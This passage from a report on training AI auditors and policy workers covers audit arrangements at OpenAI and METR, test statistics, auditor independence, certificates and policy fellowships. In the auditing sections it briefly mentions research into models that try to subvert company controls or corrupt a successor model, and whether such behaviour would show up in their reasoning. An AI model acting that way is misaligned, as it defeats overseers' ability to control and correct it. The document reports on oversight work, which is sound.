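Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long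 delay could leave users relying on a system with a known fault.

The evaluator METR accepted a similar restriction for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Readers of such reports should therefore look for a statement of what the auditor had to leave out.

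In a follow-up, the auditor checks whether the company fixed the problem and whether the conclusions still hold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

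### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a single failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a model passes all *n* tests, an auditor could report with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 3/*n*, which here is 3/300, or 1%. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still fail in 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

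The bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 300 tests were single questions, but 10% of real conversations are long, and the model fails in 30% of those. Even if it never fails in short conversations, its overall failure rate is 3%, three times the calculated upper bound. More single-question tests would lower that bound without detecting the failures in long conversations.

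Repetitive tests cause a different error. If the 300 tests are 30 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model handles every version of a question the same way, the auditor has only ten independent results. The upper bound is then about 26%. A replication based on a few questions, each asked many times, has the same weakness.

If the grader detects only half of all failures, 300 apparent passes are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. If the company fixes its model after seeing the failures and the auditor repeats the same tests, a clean result may show only that the company fixed those cases. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view or train on an auditor's test material without permission.

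An average failure rate is also a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. A criminal doesn't choose prompts at random, and a single jailbreak that works every time can be enough. To find out whether a safeguard will withstand attack, auditors need to attack it as hard as a determined opponent would.

Measurement mistakes seem common in the tools companies buy to manage AI. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A graduate who can explain why a metric is misleading would be useful to an audit team, even if they knew little about auditing.

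### What courses rarely teach

Students usually produce their own data and know where it came from, whereas auditors get much of their evidence from the client and have to consider what might be missing. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. One difficulty is that a company can undo an audited safeguard with a small change, such as switching off a safety feature.

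Course projects also tend to test finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists risks that such tests miss. A misaligned model might cause harm inside the company long before its release, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors all its internal uses of the model and how it responds to warning signs. A student who has only sent prompts to a public chatbot won't have learned how to investigate these risks.

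To keep audits independent, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms to keep audits separate from consulting. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between an AI company and an auditor. Audit firms should avoid depending too much on one client, and other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only six AI companies and earned the same from each would get 16.7% of its fees from each client, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other work.

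Researchers define "third-party" auditing differently. Groves and colleagues use "third-party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and call an auditor with a contract "second-party". By that definition, Transluce's work at OpenAI is second-party. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for independent outside organisations even when the company under review pays them.

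Clients can pressure auditors without bribing them, because an auditor who reports bad news may not be invited back. Some evaluators reduce this pressure by refusing fees. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and Transluce is taking none for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But both still need a company's permission to see its internal systems, and they could lose that access by upsetting the company.

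A company might also sue an auditor whose critical report hurts its share price, even if the auditor acted in good faith. Brundage and colleagues worry that small audit firms will turn down the riskiest systems because the possible damages far exceed their fees. They recommend legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, written so that someone remains liable when an audited system causes harm.

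A role-play could give students some practice with these problems. One group would act as a company with a model, a safety policy and a set of records, one of which shows a failed test. A second group would audit the company, and the first would lose marks if the auditors found the failure. The instructor could grade the auditors on whether they asked for the record if the company withheld it, and whether they could defend their finding against the company's objections. Students would still be under less pressure than an auditor whose firm might lose its largest client.

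### Professional certificates

The word "certified" causes confusion because it can describe a company or a person. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body checks a company's management system and issues the certificate. An accreditation body then checks that the certification body is competent, but neither check certifies the individual auditor. In Britain, the accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which is developing accreditation for this standard.

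Individuals can be certified in ISO/IEC 42001. A practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* describes certification both as a lead implementer, who helps a company set up its management system, and as an auditor. Knowing both jobs is useful, but a person who did both for the same client would be checking their own work.

The IAPP, a professional association that began in privacy, offers a certificate in AI governance. The UK government lists the certificate among the schemes that may provide some of the skills auditors need. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, a guide to AI governance jobs published by the IAPP, covers executives responsible for oversight and the staff who support them. Much of that work involves running a company's AI governance, whereas an auditor must judge whether someone else is running it well. ISACA's certificate in AI audit is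 closer to the auditor's job, but it requires an existing audit certificate, which rules out most new graduates.

It is hard to tell whether people with certificates in AI assurance do better audits. In September 2025 the UK government found the quality of existing certificates difficult to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. A fair test would be to give the same audit file, with known faults, to certificate holders and to people with similar experience but no certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would help, but auditors with the same training might agree because they had learned to overlook the same things.

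Practitioners also disagree about what a certificate should cover. The 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks, so that a specialist in testing models would not need the same training as a specialist in financial regulation.

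The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI, studied the skills AI auditors need. They concluded that every auditor needs to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector in which a system operates. Governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy, and technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. A computing graduate who has taken one safety course might have the technical knowledge and understand the risks, but would probably know little about sectors such as healthcare or banking.

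The same study found that training with practical value for auditors is scarce and relevant courses are expensive, so firms train people themselves. It also found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. To create one, the government supports a consortium that is writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Professional certification will probably start with auditing, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, published by techUK. But techUK's *One year on* reports that in September 2026 the field still had no agreed framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

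### Demand in 2026

In December 2026 six American companies promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The White House had already persuaded them to sign a broader agreement on AI in September.

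The companies' commitment to hire auditors is fairly weak. It is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Some auditors may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards they are supposed to check.

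OpenAI had already taken on Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in November (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

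These projects need few people. If each of the six companies hosted four teams of six, they would employ 144 assessors in total, less than a tenth of the number of people finishing technical research fellowships in 2026. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If companies followed that recommendation, these short projects would become permanent jobs.

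The wider AI assurance market is much larger, employing about 12,500 people in Britain by the UK government's estimate. Many of them are not outside auditors, because independent firms make up a relatively small part of the industry. Assurance firms, especially small ones, say they struggle to find and keep people with the right mix of skills. As with research organisations, that doesn't necessarily mean they have jobs for beginners.

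Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that would let beginners without accreditation take limited roles in audits, such as technical analysis, while accredited auditors led the work. They also suggest training graduate students and other academics, who already have many of the technical skills and could earn money from audits during their studies. A student who had built evaluations for a course could start by running tests and documenting the results under supervision.

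Until such a programme exists, graduates with strong technical skills could join an organisation that tests models and learn audit practice there. Those more interested in management systems could start in internal audit or cybersecurity and learn about AI later. For either group, a useful work sample would be an evaluation with its raw results, a record of the criteria chosen beforehand and a plain account of what the tests can't show.

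Students who hope to audit AI companies should also think about any money they accept from those companies. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods, and OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts. An internship at an AI company teaches students how the company works, but it could also keep them from auditing it for a while.

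## Does coursework prepare graduates for policy work?

Courses can teach future policy workers how AI models behave and what a law could require of the companies that build them. Employers have more trouble finding people who know how governments make decisions. People learn this mainly by working in or near government. Many good first jobs in policy have little to do with AI, and some are closed to foreigners.

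### First jobs

In a US congressional office, graduates often start as staff assistants or as legislative correspondents, who answer letters from voters. *Public Sector*, an unsigned guide to such jobs, lists a bachelor's degree, strong writing and a connection to the member's district among the requirements. Legislative assistants, who advise on bills, typically need two to four years of experience.

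Even staff hired for their technical knowledge cover many subjects besides AI. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes the new jobs of five technologists who had just finished a congressional fellowship. One of them, Dhruv Kathuria, handles emerging technologies for a member of the House, along with labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications. A course on alignment would help with a small part of that job.

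Junior staff at a regulator might summarise public comments on a proposed rule, and a research assistant at a think tank might gather evidence for a report. AI companies employ people to write internal policies and check that products comply with the law. Many governance jobs involve little research. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations, communications, programme management and policy engagement among the roles most in demand.

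80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* advises people starting a policy career not to limit themselves to AI jobs, because many worthwhile entry-level posts are in other subjects. *Congressional internships* describes a catch-22 in which people need to know policy workers to get a policy job, but need the job to meet them. The guide recommends internships in Congress as a way around this, since many require no previous experience.

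### A memo on outside testing

Suppose a senator asks a junior aide whether to support a bill requiring outside testing of the most powerful AI models before release. The aide has two days to write a two-page answer.

A graduate of a good safety course could write the first page of a policy memo on AI testing. The graduate would explain why a company's own tests may miss problems, and why 300 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 1%. The graduate would then compare the options: voluntary testing by a government laboratory, compulsory testing by private auditors, or compulsory testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

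The aide could also estimate how many testers the bill would require. If ten companies each release four major models a year, and each test takes six people six weeks, testing would take 1,440 person-weeks a year. At 48 working weeks a year, that would require 30 full-time testers, or more if several companies release models at once.

The second page is about getting the bill passed, starting with which committee would have jurisdiction. A bill that puts the Commerce Department in charge of testing would probably go to the Senate Commerce Committee, but one that chooses the Department of Homeland Security could go to a different committee, with a different chair. If the senator sits on only one of them, the choice of agency affects the senator's influence over the bill.

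Timing can matter as much as a bill's content. A bill introduced in December 2026 would lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the aide might recommend waiting and finding co-sponsors in the meantime. The senator will also need to answer the objection that a law is unnecessary because six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House in December 2026 to hire outside auditors.

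Then the aide has to count votes. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. Suppose 47 already support this one, eight more would join if it exempted small companies, and another six would join if it overrode state testing laws. Making both changes would bring the total to 61, or only 57 if four of the original supporters refuse to override state laws.

Some courses teach part of this. Open Casebook's plan has students check what the law allows and address an official with the power to act. But reading lists don't cover which four senators would walk away. The aide would have to ask the senators' staff, who are more likely to be frank with someone they know.

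The first page is also the easiest for an AI model to draft, because most of the facts are public. TechCongress, which runs the congressional fellowship, asks applicants for a policy memo and allows them to use AI. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that AI can help with brainstorming and editing the memo, but that selectors notice when applicants let it write large parts of their essays.

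### What policy employers want

MATS's interviews in late 2025 covered governance jobs as well as technical ones. The main skills gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct government experience. MATS Research reports that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what regulators can do.

A course could teach those facts in a few weeks. Political timing and how to build relationships across party lines would be harder to teach in a course, and MATS thinks people have to learn them through mentoring and internships in government.

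Employers also wanted people who could explain technical issues to non-experts, in meetings as well as in writing, and who could work with opponents and accept partial wins. An analyst who thinks a testing law should cover every powerful model may have to help pass one that covers only the largest few. According to MATS, some strong analysts struggle with this.

Interviewees recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, where they would take part in real policy decisions. MATS considers this far more valuable than a policy project completed in isolation, which is how most class memos are written.

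In the 80,000 Hours survey *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) concludes that one to three years of general policy experience is enough to be useful in an AI policy role. Barnes defines experience broadly to include reading a lot, building relationships, understanding legislation, contributing to public consultations and legal work.

Students could start on some of this before they graduate. For example, a class could answer a government consultation on AI testing and publish its submission. That would also follow the respondents' advice to do work in public, where employers can see it. But an employer might not count a class exercise towards the one to three years.

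A review of hiring evidence from April 2026 compiled a longer list of skills from five articles:

- knowledge of political institutions
- social skills
- clear communication
- strategic judgement
- a combination of technical and policy knowledge
- expertise in a subject such as AI chips or China's AI industry
- careful reasoning
- the ability to work independently under pressure

Few jobs require all eight skills. Courses are best suited to teaching subject expertise and careful reasoning, and they can give students practice in writing. They can do less to develop strategic judgement, because a student's bad advice has no consequences.

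This evidence is weaker than the research on technical hiring, which is itself weak. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. The April review drew partly on MATS's findings, and its most comprehensive public source on governance hiring dated from 2023. The reviewer was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. All three sources focus on employers concerned with AI safety, and an ordinary congressional office may care more about whether an applicant can answer 50 letters a day.

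### Barriers a course can't remove

Most jobs in the US federal government require American citizenship and a willingness to spend a lot of time in Washington, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Many think tanks accept non-citizens, and some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents. People working on European Union policy will probably have to live in Brussels. An international student who does well in a policy course could therefore still be ineligible for the job it was meant to prepare them for.

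Some posts require a security clearance, which lets the holder see classified information. TechCongress doesn't require its fellows to have one, but warns that committees whose work requires clearances may be reluctant to host fellows without one. Other government posts require a law or policy degree, which an AI course can supplement but not replace.

Party affiliation is also a requirement for some jobs and an obstacle to others, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (2026). An internship with a Democratic senator, for example, may make it easier to get the next job with a Democrat and harder to get one with a Republican. Students may not realise this when they accept their first offer.

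In February 2025 the Trump administration ended the Presidential Management Fellows Program, closing one route into federal agencies for people with advanced degrees. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025) describes a semifinalist with a background in public health who was still waiting for a decision when the program ended.

### Fellowships in policy

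Policy fellowships offer some of the experience that courses don't. Horizon and TechCongress place people in offices where they do the same work as other staff. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), both think tanks, mainly have fellows complete a project with a mentor.

Horizon's call for 2027 applicants appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The TechCongress details come from its *Application & Fellowship Resources* and an advert it placed in May (TechCongress, 2026). The other two columns use GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

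| | Horizon | TechCongress (early-career) | GovAI (Washington) | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | A job in an agency, Congress or a think tank | A job with a member of Congress or a committee | A research project of the fellow's choice | Research or practical policy projects |
| Length | 6 months for junior fellows; 12 for others, sometimes renewed | About 10 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Pay | Base salary of $78,000 (junior), $130,000 (fellow) or at least $190,000 (senior) | $6,500 a month | $21,000 in total | $18,000 or $24,000 in total, plus $3,000 in Washington or London |
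| Experience needed | Little for junior fellows; usually three years or a PhD for fellows | Two to six years, or a recent master's or PhD | No fixed requirement | No policy or technical background required |
| Selection | Written questions, paid work test, interviews, references | Essays, policy memo, two interviews, references | Written application, reasoning test, paid work test, interview, references | Written application, written task, recorded and live interviews |

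Horizon's salaries appear to be yearly rates, so a junior fellow would earn about $39,000 in six months. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks, so the programme won't place a new graduate directly in a Senate office. Horizon also runs an online Career Accelerator from September to May. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes it as suitable for final-year undergraduates who want help finding a first job.

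TechCongress excludes recent bachelor's graduates with no full-time work experience, and internships don't count. It accepts only US citizens and people eligible for DACA, a programme for some immigrants who arrived as children. GovAI requires the right to work in the United States, while IAPS lets fellows work remotely from many other countries.

These programmes train fellows in what their organisers think newcomers lack. TechCongress begins with three weeks of orientation, including workshops on committee jurisdiction, floor procedure, memo writing and oversight letters. Fellows then have three weeks to find an office that will take them. Horizon gives fellows about three months of part-time training in policy analysis and how the federal government works before they look for a placement. A university could teach much of this material, but it couldn't as easily give students a paid placement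 in Congress.

According to an April 2026 estimate, 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for AI safety policy and governance, and a few hundred people finish them each year. The number of graduates is a guess, but it is far below the 2,000 to 2,500 expected to finish technical fellowships in 2026. At least a few of the governance programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications.

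### Where policy fellows go

Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after its fellowship. It doesn't say how many work on AI or how long they stayed. Horizon also selected people who wanted such careers and then paid them to gain the experience employers ask for.

The share of TechCongress fellows who stay in policy work depends heavily on how that work is defined. By the end of 2025, 35 of its 130 fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff. In its guidance for applicants, TechCongress says about a third of fellows go into government, a third into think tanks or civil society, and a third into industry jobs that involve more policy. In a job advert, it says over two-thirds stay in the "public sector", which seems to include think tanks and civil society. If policy jobs in industry also count, the share is nearly 100%.

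GovAI and IAPS name some of their alumni's employers but give no placement rate. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025. Alumni of that year's programmes went on to work at Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. More than half of the latest IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, so three months was often too short to finish a project or find a job.

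The best evidence that a placement can change someone's career comes from outside AI. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) studied 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American public-sector fellowships. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but did not get an offer or a placement. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap later shrank but was still detectable eight years after the fellowships began.

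Linos and colleagues compared how much each group changed. Suppose 10% of fellows and 15% of finalists worked in government before applying, and 70% and 45% did so afterwards. The fellows' share rose by 60 percentage points and the finalists' by 30, so the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points. This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups, but it would overstate the effect if agencies chose people who were about to enter government anyway.

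Even without a fellowship, 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point in the following years. That is a useful check on Horizon's 90%, although the two figures measure different things. Some of Horizon's alumni would presumably have found policy jobs without it.

The effect may also be smaller for technologists, who can often earn more in industry. A report by Sarah Schacht on three early technology fellowships concluded that the programs needed to do more to keep fellows in government afterwards, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*.

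### Policy degree or computing degree?

The 2026 calls for applicants don't clearly favour either a law or public policy graduate who took one AI course or a computing graduate who took one governance course. Horizon accepts relevant coursework as evidence of expertise and has helped lawyers, historians and engineers enter public service. Both graduates could apply as junior fellows.

TechCongress suits the computing student better, provided they have a master's degree or two years of work. Applicants from less technical backgrounds can apply if they can understand highly technical ideas and explain them simply. But TechCongress states that all its fellows have had professional experience building or analysing technology, or putting technology policy into practice. One AI course probably wouldn't make up for lacking that experience.

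Policy students may have an advantage over computing students in ordinary government jobs. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to Congress, advertised for a technology analyst at $99,200 to $128,956. It asked for an understanding of how policy on intelligent systems had developed and the legislative issues it raised (*Analyst in Science and Technology Policy Job in Washington, DC*, 2024). A computing student with one governance course would know little of that history, though the job was too senior for most new graduates in either field.

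Successful applicants often have substantial experience beyond a degree and a course. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Michael Endrias, a law student who had already worked in the US Senate and at organisations concerned with internet policy and surveillance. Another fellow, Severin Field, has a master's in computer science and had already worked as an engineer at Intel and completed a MATS fellowship.

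People already working in policy have several ways to learn about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* teaches 20 conservative policy professionals part-time for eight weeks. Georgetown University runs the *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* for congressional staff, and Imperial College London trained 20 British civil servants in 2025, according to Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice*. But a computer scientist who wants to learn how a Senate office works usually has to leave their job. For students of either policy or computer science, an internship in a government office would probably be more useful than a second AI course.

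### Real clients

A policy clinic is a course in which students advise a real client, such as a legislator or a charity, under a teacher's supervision. *2025 First-Year Fellows*, from Dartmouth College's Rockefeller Center, mentions the college's Policy Research Shop, which produces briefs and has a website section for legislators. The shop covers public policy in general rather than AI.

Students in an AI clinic could write the testing memo for a state legislator. They would ask the committee's staff when the bill might get a hearing, find out which agency could enforce it, and talk to companies that oppose it. Halfway through the term, the legislator might reject their recommendation because the state can't afford it. The students would then need to find a cheaper option before the hearing, and the teacher could grade both versions of the memo.

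There is also policy work at the state level. One IAPS fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, supported the implementation of state AI safety laws with The Future Society, a non-profit. A clinic would need a teacher with contacts in the legislature and a client willing to answer students' questions. Students would leave with a reference from someone who had used their advice, which a policy employer should value more than a professor's praise.
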